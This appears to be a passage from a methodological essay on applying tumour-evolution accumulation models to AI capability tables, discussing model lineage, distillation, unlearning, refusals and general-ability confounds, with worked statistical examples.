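The rule works badly when testers miss capabilities. If a base model has a capability, eight releases inherit it and testers miss it 10% of the time, they have a 57% chance of missing it in at least one release. Applying the rule would then give the wrong result that the base model lacked the capability and the other releases gained it later, which brings back the false evidence that the reconstruction was meant to remove.

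AI researchers can often avoid this problem by testing the ancestor itself, which biologists can seldom do because most ancestors are extinct. But a base model that has not learned to follow instructions may fail a long test even if it has the necessary skills. Testing the earliest release that can follow instructions may better show which capabilities the lineage started with.

### What ancestry does to the example table

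In most of Johnston's simulations, ignoring ancestry made little difference to the inferred order. It had more effect on the stated uncertainty, which was too small because the program counted the same evidence several times. The order became less accurate mainly when one lineage was heavily overrepresented, as in the example with eight descendants. A table of AI models could easily be that unbalanced, because developers build many more models on some base models than on others.

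An experiment by Fernø and colleagues shows how duplicate samples affect uncertainty. They invented two datasets in which features appeared in opposite orders, with four samples in each. Their method found that features 1 and 5 came at different stages in the two datasets. They then included every sample three times. The estimated orders stayed the same, but the uncertainty shrank and the method also reported differences for features 2 and 4. The researchers were illustrating the effect of a larger sample, but the copies contained no new information. Including near-identical releases of one AI model would shrink the uncertainty in much the same way.

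In the example table, all six snapshots with R also have S, which would happen 13% of the time if the two were unrelated. Now suppose that the two SR snapshots are releases of one base model and the four SBR snapshots are releases of another. Keeping one row for each base model leaves 16 rows, of which 11 have S and two have R. The chance that both rows with R would also have S is

11/16 × 10/15 = 0.46.

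An oncogenetic tree fitted to the 16 rows is the same as before, with S as the parent of both B and R. But there is now almost no evidence that R needs S, because unrelated capabilities would produce the same pattern nearly half the time. The share of rows with S that also have R falls from 40% to 18%.

Shared ancestry among the other snapshots matters too. If the five snapshots with only S came from one base model and the four SB snapshots from another, only nine rows would remain, four of them with S, and the chance would be 4/9 × 3/8, or 0.17. A researcher therefore has to trace the ancestry of every model in the table, not only of those with the most worrying capability.

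Keeping one row per lineage discards real differences between releases. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of how much information related rows contain. If each lineage has *m* snapshots whose results have a correlation of ρ, then *n* snapshots contain about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) unrelated ones. With a correlation of 0.8, 30 snapshots in ten lineages of three would contain about as much information as 12 unrelated snapshots, fewer than the roughly 40 needed to test whether R requires S.

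### Finding out which models are related

The easiest source of information about a model's ancestry is the developer's documentation. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, developers can name the base model they started from. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a collection of 455 models from the site with explicit links of this kind, some with three generations of ancestors. But these models are small, with at most three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Developers don't have to declare a base model, and Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that no mechanism checks the declarations. Companies that only sell access to a model can keep its ancestry private.

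Researchers can also estimate ancestry from what models write. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method from population genetics, which compares how often different variants of a gene occur in two populations. In their version, a short piece of text takes the place of a gene, and the ways a model continues it take the place of the variants. Each model continues 128 texts, 32 times each. If P₁(a) and P₂(a) are the shares of the two models' answers that begin with continuation a, then

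similarity = Σ P₁(a)P₂(a) / √(Σ P₁(a)² × Σ P₂(a)²)

where the sums cover all the texts and continuations. Suppose there is only one text, which the first model continues with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, while the second uses each half the time. Their similarity is 0.5 / √(0.68 × 0.5), or 0.86. Two models that always agreed would score 1, and two that never agreed would score 0. The negative logarithm of the similarity serves as a distance, and a standard algorithm turns the distances into a family tree.

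Yax and colleagues first tried PhyloLM on five models from the Mistral family whose ancestry the developers had disclosed. It recovered the true tree when it used mathematical texts, but when it used computer code it got the branches right and put the root in the wrong place. They then applied it to 111 open models and 45 closed ones, and it mostly grouped them into their known families.

The distances also predicted scores on six standard benchmarks, explaining about half of the variation between models, even in families the researchers had left out when fitting the prediction. Models that produce similar text therefore tend to get similar scores, which is another reason not to treat related models as independent.

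PhyloLM can show that two models are close, but not which came from the other, because it places every model at the end of a branch, even one like Mistral 7B, from which others in the comparison descend. Yax and colleagues could compare only 14 of the 45 closed models directly with the open ones, because most closed models are available only through chat services, which add their own text to the user's prompt.

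A larger difficulty is that models can resemble each other without sharing a base model. PhyloLM mixed up the OPT, Pythia and Falcon families, probably because their developers trained them on similar collections of web pages. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) measured this effect by comparing the next words that 32 open models gave the highest probability in 250 short texts. Models trained separately on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for models and their base models, and 0.22 for models with no documented relationship. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the first two figures were nearly equal, at 0.35 and 0.33. High similarity therefore can't show whether two models share a base model or only training data.

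This distinction may matter less for an accumulation model than for checking a licence. Two models that learned the same skills from the same data aren't fully independent evidence about order, even if their developers trained them separately. But reconstructing ancestors requires knowing which model came from which. Ogawa and colleagues estimate this from how a model responds to its own training examples. Further training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it, and later versions inherit much of the increase. On 25 small family trees, their method identified the correct parent for 74% of models when they had the training examples, while guessing would be right about 17% of the time in a tree of seven models. The method also needs a list of all the training tasks and every model in the family, which outsiders are unlikely to have for a commercial model.

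### Why the family tree becomes a network

Even complete records might not produce a tree, because capabilities can pass between lineages. The main route is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. DeepSeek made a series of smaller models by training base models from the Qwen and Llama families on answers from its own model, R1. Each of these models therefore has two parents, its base model and R1. Wu and colleagues found that the closest relative of the 14-billion-parameter version was another distilled model with a different base model but the same teacher.

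Distillation also takes place between rival companies. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts to collect outputs from their models, according to Just Security, a site on national security law. Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents and other documents and found further evidence of distillation, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). These numbers measure the scale of the copying, but not which capabilities the new models gained from it.

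*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) presents a way to trace a distilled model's outputs to the models they came from, and applies it to three open models. Developers can also merge two or more models by combining their parameters. Ogawa and colleagues leave merged models out of their study because they don't fit a tree.

Bacteria have a similar complication. In tuberculosis, drug resistance usually comes from chromosomal mutations, which a bacterium passes to its descendants. But *Klebsiella pneumoniae* often acquires resistance genes from other bacteria on small loops of DNA called plasmids, so two distantly related lineages can share a resistance that their common ancestor lacked. If one plasmid carries two resistance genes, the bacterium gains both at once, and we can't infer from the pair whether either gene depends on the other.

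Distillation could have the same effect on a capability table. Suppose a teacher model has S and R, and five companies train models on its outputs. If all five models gain both capabilities, the table will have five more snapshots in which R appears with S. These snapshots come from different companies and base models, but they may only be copies of the teacher's combination.

Programs such as HyperTraPS are designed for family trees in which each model has one parent, so a researcher who suspects distillation can instead repeat the analysis with different groupings. One version might keep one row per base model, another might merge models with the same teacher, and a third might keep one row per company. If part of the order appears under all three groupings, shared ancestry is unlikely to explain it. The researcher should estimate uncertainty from the version with the fewest rows that the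 known links between models can justify.

### Profiles that no model has

AISI's charts of the best results from any developer are useful for tracking what AI can do, but they can misrepresent the order in which models gain capabilities. In the following constructed example, two companies' models gain the same capabilities in opposite orders.

| Month | Company 1's best model | Company 2's best model | Pooled profile |
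|---|---|---|---|
| January | Cyber | None | Cyber |
| March | Cyber | Biology | Both |
| November | Cyber | Both | Both |
| December | Both | Both | Both |

In the pooled record, the biology capability appears two months after the cyber capability. But Company 1 took 11 months to add biology to its cyber capability, and Company 2 gained biology first. No model had both capabilities until November, eight months after both had appeared in the pooled record.

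A table of pooled profiles, with one row per quarter, would also fit a chain perfectly whatever the companies did. Once any model passes a test, every later row includes that capability, so each row contains everything in the row before it. An oncogenetic tree fitted to 20 such rows would seem to have strong support, but the rows only show the order in which the tests were first passed and contain no evidence that one capability requires another.

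The pooled profile correctly describes what a criminal with access to both companies' models in March could attempt, because they could use one for cyber attacks and the other for biology. It doesn't describe what one model could do alone, or what a model must learn first. Diaz-Uriarte and Johnston make a similar point about cancer research, where it is often unclear whether an accumulation model describes a cell, a tumour or a patient.

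The confusion in cancer research arises partly from bulk sequencing, which reads the DNA of many cells together. If some cells in a tumour have mutation A and others have mutation B, the result shows both, even if no cell has both. Diaz-Uriarte and Johnston question how a method could use such a mixture to correctly infer which mutations depend on each other inside a cell.

Sprouffske, Pepper and Maley (2011), in *Accurate Reconstruction of the Temporal Order of Mutations in Neoplastic Progression*, studied the problem by simulating tumours growing in the lining of the colon. The simulation recorded the order in which each cell gained its mutations, so they could compare the true order with the one inferred from many tumours at different stages. Only 7.3% of the cells had followed the inferred linear order, and in 41% of the tumours no cell had. Oncogenetic trees did similarly badly.

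The researchers then took several biopsies from each simulated tumour and used the differences between them to reconstruct its family tree of cells. The resulting order was consistent with the histories of 99.7% of the cells. The simulation therefore shows that one mixed sample per tumour is a poor way to recover the order within cells, not that the order is impossible to recover. As Diaz-Uriarte and Johnston note, an order that fails this test may still be useful for other purposes, such as sorting patients by likely outcome.

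AI researchers can avoid most of this mixing because testers run each model separately. They need results for each named snapshot instead of a chart of the best scores, and they shouldn't fill a missing cell with a result from a sister model. The closest equivalent to taking several biopsies is testing successive versions from one lineage. If a company's spring version has S, its summer version has S and R, and its autumn version has all three capabilities, the order in that lineage is clear without an accumulation model, provided the earlier failures were genuine.

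### Testing whether companies follow the same order

Even with a separate row for every model, one tree may not suit every company. *Uncovering the subtype-specific temporal order of cancer pathway dysregulation* criticises cancer methods that assume one order for all patients, because subtypes of a cancer may develop differently.

Fernø and colleagues provide a way to check for such differences. For two companies, it would work as follows:

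1. Fit the same kind of accumulation model to each company's snapshots separately.
2. For each pair of capabilities, use the fitted model to calculate the probability that one is already present when a model gains the other.
3. Draw new tables at random from each company's rows, allowing repeats, and refit the model to each one. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the probabilities are.
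4. Report a difference only if it is both large and consistent across the new tables.

By default, the method counts two companies' orders as different if B has less than a 25% chance of coming before R in more than 80% of one company's tables, and more than a 75% chance in more than 80% of the other's. This rule ignores differences that are statistically clear but too small to matter. For example, if the estimated chances were 20% for one company and 25% for the other, each accurate to within one percentage point, the companies would differ, but R would usually come first at both.

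Comparing pairs of capabilities also avoids a misleading result when only one capability's position differs between companies. Suppose one company's models gain A, B, C and D in that order, and another's gain D first and then A, B and C. Both companies' models gain A before B and B before C, and only the position of D differs. Comparing whole profiles would make the companies appear to have nothing in common, because their profiles don't match after the first, second or third gain.

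Fernø and colleagues applied the method to *Klebsiella* and found that several kinds of drug resistance, including resistance to carbapenem antibiotics, appeared at different stages in Gambia than in South Korea. In data on 2,658 cancers of 38 types, they found differences even between cancers of the same organ. For instance, changes to chromosome 17 came earlier in one type of kidney cancer than in another.

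AI companies would be harder to compare because each has few independent lineages. Drawing individual rows at random would treat ten releases of one base model as ten separate results, so the researcher should draw whole lineages. Suppose every lineage at one company gained cyber capability before biology, and every lineage at another gained biology first. With three lineages at each company, randomly shuffling the six results would separate the companies this completely 10% of the time, and with four at each, 3% of the time. One or two base models are too few to give convincing evidence of a company's typical order, and failing to find a difference between companies would not show that they follow the same path.

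If the researcher doesn't know how to group the models, fitting HyperTraPS to all of them may help. Greenbury and colleagues found that competing paths leave a recognisable pattern, in which a feature tends to come either early or late. HyperTraPS easily distinguished eight separate paths through 16 features in their artificial data, although those data had no test errors.

When companies differ, the researcher should fit a separate tree model for each group that has enough lineages, and use that group's order to predict which capabilities its next AI model will gain. Most groups will be too small for this, and it is then safer to keep only the parts of the order on which the companies agree and leave the other pairs unordered. A disagreement can also show that neither of two capabilities is a prerequisite for the other, as when one company's models gained B without R, another's gained R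 without B, and the tests were right.

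## Capabilities that are removed, hidden or lost

Testing successive versions of an AI model can reveal the order in which it gained capabilities, but a later version sometimes fails a test that an earlier one passed. Most accumulation models can't represent this because they assume that a capability, once gained, is never lost. They therefore treat every capability recorded as absent as one not yet gained. A capability may also be recorded as absent because the developer kept the AI model from learning it, removed it or trained the model to withhold it, or because the model lost it by accident in later training.

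### Skills that a model never learns

Developers can filter a subject out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. They tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance, and their unrelated abilities did not suffer. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training.

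In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match a model trained with whole documents removed. In an accumulation model, filtering would therefore make the rate of gaining the capability very low, but not necessarily zero.

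A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. The same snapshot might therefore show a capability in a test with web search but not in a test without it.

Developers can also leave out training that would build a skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5 as a general-purpose model without specific training for cyber tasks. Opus 5 found software vulnerabilities in 79.4% of tests, compared with 80% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5, according to Quartz (2026). But it produced working attacks in only four challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. In a table of Anthropic's models ordered by release date, this could look like a lost capability, although Opus 5 may never have had it.

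### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to remove knowledge from a model after training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of methods, distinguishes three results: the model only stops giving the relevant answers, the knowledge becomes weaker, or the knowledge is gone. Most methods that adjust the model's parameters by gradient descent, the usual training procedure, only stop the answers, and true forgetting remains an open problem. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes repeated findings that unlearned models still leak information. Further training can restore much of the knowledge, even unintentionally. A lineage may therefore gain a capability, seem to lose it and then show it again in a later release.

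Unlearning can also affect more than its target. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests to stop models from reproducing songs and books, and found that the choice of data to forget determines both what a model can unlearn and what else is damaged. If something similar happens with dangerous capabilities, removing one could change several columns of the table.

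Companies don't always explain how they limited a model's capabilities. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that it experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. Outsiders can't tell from this statement whether the model lost those skills or never fully gained them.

### Refusals and accidental losses

A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic blocks some biology and cyber tasks in Fable 5. A table based on what users can get from each would show different capability profiles. A change in company policy can also look like a gain in capability. Anthropic applied almost the same safeguards to Opus 5 as to Fable 5, but allowed Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities.

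The system card says its results come from the final version of the model, with safeguards, unless stated otherwise. Anthropic also has a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Rathi and Radford found that models with almost no medical knowledge could still learn to refuse medical questions, so a refusal alone doesn't show whether a model has the capability.

Models can also lose skills when developers train them for something else. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 public tests. They counted the questions each model answered correctly before the extra training but got wrong afterwards. They also corrected for guessing, because a model that guesses both times on questions with two options will go from right to wrong on about a quarter of them.

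Most of the losses were low to moderate, and larger models generally lost less. Some losses may not have been real, because models specialised in programming sometimes followed an answer with code, which made the answer hard to extract. Showing these models a few examples of the expected format reduced the problem. Harmon and colleagues caution that their measure may count knowledge as lost when they have only failed to draw it out of the model.

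Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run could have similar effects. A small loss changes a capability table only if it moves a score below the cut-off.

### Which absences break irreversibility

The answer depends on what the columns mean. The next table applies if they record what a snapshot can do when testers make a serious effort to elicit it.

| Cause of the absence | State of the capability | Effect on the analysis |
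|---|---|---|
| Filtered data or withheld training | Never gained | "Absent" is correct, but the model developed under different constraints |
| Unlearning that erases knowledge | Gained, then lost | Breaks irreversibility |
| Unlearning that only suppresses answers | Present but hidden | Measurement error |
| Refusal | Present but withheld | Measurement error |
| Later training or compression | Lost, or harder to draw out | Breaks irreversibility only if the loss is real |

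If the columns instead record what an ordinary user can get, a new refusal is a real loss. That table would be useful for studying public access, but the order inferred from it would partly reflect the companies' safety policies.

Filtering is like preventing a mutation in cancer, and successful unlearning is like cancelling the mutation's effects later. Diaz-Uriarte and colleagues consider a drug that inactivates a mutated gene. If doctors block mutation A from the start, no tumour ever has it. If they instead inactivate A in a tumour that already has A and B, the tumour looks as if it had only B, and it can then gain C.

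If A is a prerequisite for B, a model that could not learn A should never gain B, but a model that learned both and then lost A may keep B. Its profile, with B but not A, would make it look as if B does not need A. In Diaz-Uriarte and colleagues' version of late inactivation, a tumour that has lost A gains further mutations at the same rate as one that never had it. That may not hold for AI, because knowledge that unlearning has only suppressed could still help a model learn other skills.

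### Removing one capability from the example table

Suppose that in the example table, the developers of the four snapshots with all three capabilities use unlearning to remove B (troubleshooting laboratory experiments). Those four profiles change from SBR to SR, and nothing else changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots with S | 15 | 15 |
| Snapshots with B | 9 | 5 |
| Snapshots with R | 6 | 6 |
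| Snapshots with both B and R | 4 | 0 |
| Weight of the edge from S to B | −0.300 | −0.223 |
| Weight of the edge from the root to B | −0.372 | −0.223 |
| Weight of the edge from S to R | −0.049 | −0.049 |

B (biology) was more common than R (self-copying) and is now rarer, so going by frequency, biology would appear to come after self-copying instead of before it. The tree also no longer gives B a clear parent. S (completing long software tasks) is present in four of the five snapshots with B, or 80%, and 80% of all snapshots have S or B. Because these percentages are equal, the edges to B from S and from the root tie under the rule for choosing between a parent and the root.

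B and R now seem mutually exclusive, although four of the snapshots had both before the developers intervened. If the two capabilities occurred independently, we would expect 1.5 snapshots to have both, and there would be a 13% chance that none did. The absence of overlap is therefore weak evidence of exclusivity, but with 40 unrelated snapshots in the same proportions, the chance would fall to 1.5%. A mutual hazard network fitted to such a table could wrongly show biology inhibiting self-copying, and a safety team might conclude that a model with strong biology skills is unlikely to copy itself.

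An error model would not solve the problem. If testers miss a capability 10% of the time, the chance that they miss B in all four snapshots is one in 10,000, so a program would probably treat the absences as real. According to Diaz-Uriarte and Johnston, the standard versions of mutual hazard networks, HyperTraPS and HyperHMM have no error model.

If the developers had filtered biology out of the training data, the same SR profiles would be real evidence that R does not require B, because the four snapshots would have gained R without ever having B. The researcher therefore needs to know why each capability is missing.

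### What survives when losses are random

In January 2026, Johnston tested how much assuming irreversibility matters by simulating data with losses and fitting models that don't allow them. The main comparison used twelve features and 400 observations connected by a simulated family tree. In some simulations all subjects followed one path, and in others each followed one of two opposite paths. Some paths were "hard", with strict rules about what came next, and others were "soft", with independent features that had different rates. He ran the simulations with and without losses.

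HyperHMM recovered the order along a single hard path well despite losses. It recovered at least 75% of the true steps, counting a step as recovered if the fitted model gave it a probability above 5%. Losses made the order along a soft path less distinct. With two opposite paths, HyperHMM still found both but estimated them less precisely. Johnston concluded that a small sample usually harmed the estimates more than losses did.

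In a smaller example, four features appear in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, but some subjects later lose feature 1. A model without losses wrongly adds a path on which feature 2 comes first, because some subjects have feature 2 but not feature 1. The model still recovered seven of the eight likely gains.

The estimated effects of one feature on another were much less reliable. Without losses, HyperTraPS inferred that feature 1 promoted feature 2 and that feature 2 promoted feature 3. When the data included losses of feature 1, it inferred very different effects, although features were gained in the same way. Johnston also warns against trusting the stated uncertainty of any of these results when features can be lost.

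He then compared models with and without losses on real data about resistance to five drugs in *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, which can easily lose the plasmids that carry its resistance genes. The two kinds of model inferred very similar orders. The main difference was that the model with losses sometimes included early gains that the bacteria then reversed. The model without losses did much better on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that is lower for models with a better fit and fewer parameters. In three further random samples of the data, its scores were all below 400, while those of the model with losses were all above 500. The simpler model was therefore adequate for those data, but this does not show that the bacteria never lose resistance.

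### Why a common capability may not be an early one

When subjects can lose features, the frequency of a feature no longer depends only on how quickly they gain it. Suppose models without a capability gain it at rate α, and models with it lose it at rate β. If a share *p* of the models have it, the numbers stop changing when gains equal losses:

α(1 − p) = βp, so p = α / (α + β)

Suppose AI models take six months on average to gain biology, a rate of two per year, and developers remove it at the same rate. In the long run, 2 / (2 + 2), or 50%, of AI models will have it. Suppose they take two years on average to gain self-copying, a rate of 0.5 per year, and lose it at a rate of 0.125 per year. Then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 80%, will have it. An irreversible tree model, which assumes capabilities are never lost, would tend to place self-copying first, although AI models gain biology four times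 as fast.

Johnston simulated an extreme case in which subjects gained all features at the same rate but lost them at different rates. The fitted model still tended to order the features, entirely because of the losses. The formula is exact only when features are independent and the process has run for a long time, but most AI lineages are young. If every model starts with neither capability, about 32% would have biology after three months and 12% would have self-copying, so the frequencies would still suggest the right order. Self-copying would become more common than biology only after about a year and a half.

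### A model that allows losses

*A hypercubic Mk model framework for capturing reversibility* (Johnston and Diaz-Uriarte, 2024) introduced HyperMk, a model in which subjects can both gain and lose features. It builds on the Mk model, which biologists use to study how species change between a fixed number of states. In HyperMk, every possible profile is a state. A subject moves between states by gaining or losing one feature at a time, and each move has its own rate.

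Allowing losses doubles the number of rates. Three capabilities have 12 possible gains and 12 possible losses, so the full model has 24 rates, more than the number of snapshots in the example table. With seven capabilities, it has 896 rates. Each extra feature also makes the program at least ten times slower, so Johnston and Diaz-Uriarte consider more than seven features impractical with their software. It is also difficult to get the program to converge on the best rates, because a subject could have reached its profile by any number of gains and losses.

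When the data contain clear signs of loss, the extra rates can be worthwhile. Johnston and Diaz-Uriarte compared AIC scores for several datasets, each with five features:

| Data | Without losses | With losses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no losses | 125.8 | 142.7 |
| Simulated, first feature sometimes lost | 172.6 | 130.0 |
| Drug resistance in 150 tuberculosis samples | 635.7 | 561.3 |

The model without losses also scored better on the 87 ovarian tumours. In the tuberculosis data, the model with losses inferred that bacteria had lost resistance to streptomycin and ethambutol, but both models found much the same order of gains.

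HyperMk could handle the three capabilities in the example table, but one test of each snapshot would give it little information. A snapshot with S and R might have gained R directly after S, or it might have had all three capabilities and lost B. Tests of successive versions would be more useful. If a spring version had B and its autumn successor did not, the program could use that as direct evidence of a loss.

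### Why removals by developers are harder to handle

In Johnston's simulations, features were lost at fixed rates, either the same for every feature or specific to each one, regardless of what other features a subject had. Johnston notes that in real processes one feature could affect the loss of another, and that such effects cannot be inferred with a model that leaves out losses.

In AI, whether a capability is removed probably depends on which other capabilities the model has. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 because that model was much less capable than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks. If companies restrict their strongest models most, they will hide dangerous capabilities in the snapshots that are likely to have several others.

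This is what happened in the modified example table. If four of the nine snapshots with B had lost it at random, the chance of the losses falling on exactly the four that also had R would be one in 126. Random losses would usually have left some snapshots with both capabilities, so the false exclusivity came mainly from which snapshots lost B.

Developers also restrict several capabilities at once, as Anthropic did with biology and cyber tasks in Fable 5. This can create a false association. If 40 models are evenly divided among those with neither capability, only biology, only cyber and both, the two capabilities are unrelated. If developers then block both capabilities in half of each group, ten models will still show biology and ten will still show cyber, including five that show both. We would expect only 2.5 to show both by chance, so the capabilities would seem to promote each other.

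Johnston's result is therefore most useful for skills that nobody deliberately removes, such as completing long software tasks. It gives much weaker support for the inferred order of biology, cyber and self-copying capabilities, which developers have the strongest reasons to restrict. A table of 30 systems is also far smaller than his sample of 400 observations.

The best remedy is to use results from before the removal, or from a version without safeguards. If a company publishes neither, the researcher should record a capability as unknown when there is reason to think the company suppressed it. In the modified example table, B would then be present in five to nine snapshots and R in six, so the table could not show which is more common.

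## Telling a prerequisite from a difference in difficulty

A table of capabilities can suggest prerequisites that don't exist, even if the table is complete, the snapshots are unrelated and no capability is ever lost. Suppose someone puts butter, candle wax and lead in an oven, heats it to a random temperature and records what melts. Butter melts at about 35 °C, wax at about 60 °C and lead at 327 °C, so the lead never melts unless the wax does too. A thousand repetitions would give a table that perfectly fits a chain from butter to wax to lead, even though the lead would melt just as well without the wax.

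General ability may play the part of the oven's temperature in AI, because developers keep making models better at almost everything.

### Two unrelated capabilities

An invented example shows how often this could happen. AI models gain an easy capability after six months on average (a rate of 2 per year) and a hard one after two years (a rate of 0.5 per year). Neither capability affects the other. Testers test each model once, at a random time drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of one year (a rate of 1 per year).

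For a model with neither capability, the rates of the three things that can happen next add up to 3.5. The profiles follow from which comes first:

- Testing comes first with probability 1/3.5, so 28.6% of snapshots have neither capability.
- The easy capability comes first with probability 2/3.5. Testing then comes before the hard capability with probability 1/1.5, so 38.1% have only the easy one.
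- The hard capability comes first with probability 0.5/3.5. Testing then comes before the easy capability with probability 1/3, so 4.8% have only the hard one.
- The remaining 28.6% have both.

Only the 4.8% of snapshots with the hard capability but not the easy one would contradict the claim that the hard capability requires the easy one. The chance that 20 snapshots include no such exception is 0.952²⁰, or about 0.37. More than a third of tables this size would therefore make the easy capability look like a prerequisite when it isn't.

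The risk grows with the difference in difficulty. In the next table, the hard capability always has a rate of 0.5.

| Rate of the easy capability | Snapshots with only the hard one | Chance of no exception in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (equally hard) | 16.7% | 3% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 12% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 38% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 92% |

A larger table helps only if the researcher looks for exceptions, not just an association. With rates of 2 and 0.5, it takes 62 independent snapshots to have a 95% chance of at least one exception. Meanwhile, the association between the two capabilities becomes more convincing. In a table of 100 snapshots with the expected shares, a standard test would reject independence with a p-value of about 0.004. Desper and colleagues' formula would also make the easy capability the parent of the hard one, because 86% of snapshots with the hard capability have the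 easy one, while 71% of all snapshots have at least one of the two. The 40 snapshots estimated earlier for testing whether self-copying (R) needs software skill (S) would therefore help to rule out a coincidence, but not a difference in difficulty.

Test errors make exceptions harder to interpret. Suppose testers miss the easy capability in 10% of the models that have it. If the hard capability required the easy one, and 28.6% of models had both, about 2.9% of snapshots would wrongly show the hard one alone. If the two were unrelated, 7.6% would show the hard one alone. A table of 20 snapshots would have exactly one exception 33% of the time in the first case and 34% in the second. A single exception, like the example table's snapshot with laboratory troubleshooting (B) but not S, would therefore be almost no evidence either way.

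The association in this example comes entirely from testing the models at different ages. Among snapshots taken at exactly six months, 63% have the easy capability whether or not they have the hard one. A researcher could therefore try to compare models at the same stage of development. In AI that means models of equal general ability, which is harder to measure than age.

### Guttman scales and general ability

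In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman described sets of test items in which anyone who passes one item also passes every easier one. With ten items, such a Guttman scale allows only 11 of the 1,024 possible pass/fail profiles, and a chain of ten prerequisites allows the same 11. Diaz-Uriarte and Johnston note that any of the accumulation models with strict dependencies can fit such nested profiles perfectly, so a perfect fit can't distinguish a chain of prerequisites from a single scale of difficulty.

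Real test scores are less tidy, and psychologists use factor analysis to find out how much they have in common. In its simplest form, factor analysis treats each score as a sum of two parts:

score = loading × general ability + remainder

The loading measures how strongly a test depends on the shared ability, and the remainder covers measurement error and factors specific to that test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applies this method to AI by treating language models as the people who take the test and tasks as its questions. It describes the analogy as mathematical, not as a claim that models think like people.

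An early study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023), found no single dominant ability. According to Kearns, it covered 29 models and 34 tasks, and the largest of its three factors explained 33% of the variance the tasks shared. Larger studies have found a stronger general factor. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one that explained 66% of the variance in the results of 591 models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variance between 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks.

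A factor that strong could produce much of the pattern in the example table. If one factor explained 75% of the variance in every test and the tests had nothing else in common, any two tests would have a correlation of 0.75. The next table gives the number of snapshots out of 20 if each pair of S, B and R had that correlation, scores followed a bell curve, and the three capabilities were as common as in the example table.

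| Profile | Observed | If unrelated | With one shared ability | Fitted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B without S | 1 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| R without S | 0 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| R without B | 2 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

If the capabilities shared one underlying ability and had no prerequisites, about 90% of such tables would have no snapshot with R but not S. The real correlation between dangerous capabilities could be lower, because these studies used ordinary benchmarks and tested models that varied widely in strength. But anyone who claims that R requires S has to show that general ability can't explain the pattern.

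### Separating ability from size

The obvious correction is to compare models of the same size. Kearns tried a version of this using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. The models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns concluded that it was largely a stand-in for size.

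In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, size influences several abilities, which then influence the test scores along an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor disappeared in this version, and the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

However, accounting for size may not be why the general factor split. When Kearns kept the S-shaped curve but left out size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Removing the effect of size from the scores reduced the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Two models of equal size can differ in general ability, for instance because one developer used more or better training data. Comparing models of the same size would therefore remove only part of the problem, and companies often don't publish the size of their leading models.

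Kearns's three factors also rose one after another as models grew. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects. The second involved logical deduction and recognising sarcasm. The third, which appeared mostly in the largest models, involved keeping track of objects as they change places. If a researcher recorded each ability as present or absent in each model, an oncogenetic tree might well arrange them in a chain. Kearns makes no causal claim about them, because the data are only observational.

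A better measure of general ability would be a model's average score on many tests unrelated to the capabilities in question. The researcher could then check whether, among models with similar averages, R still appears only with S. The average shouldn't include software tests, because models with equal averages would then have similar software skills, and a real effect of S on R would be hard to see. In a table of 30 systems, though, each group of similar models would contain only a few snapshots.

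### Different explanations for the same table

Even perfectly measured profiles may not show how capabilities affect one another. Each row of the next table describes a different process that produces exactly the same shares of profiles as the invented example above.

| Process | Easy, before hard | Easy, after hard | Hard, before easy | Hard, after easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither affects the other | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
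| Easy promotes hard | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
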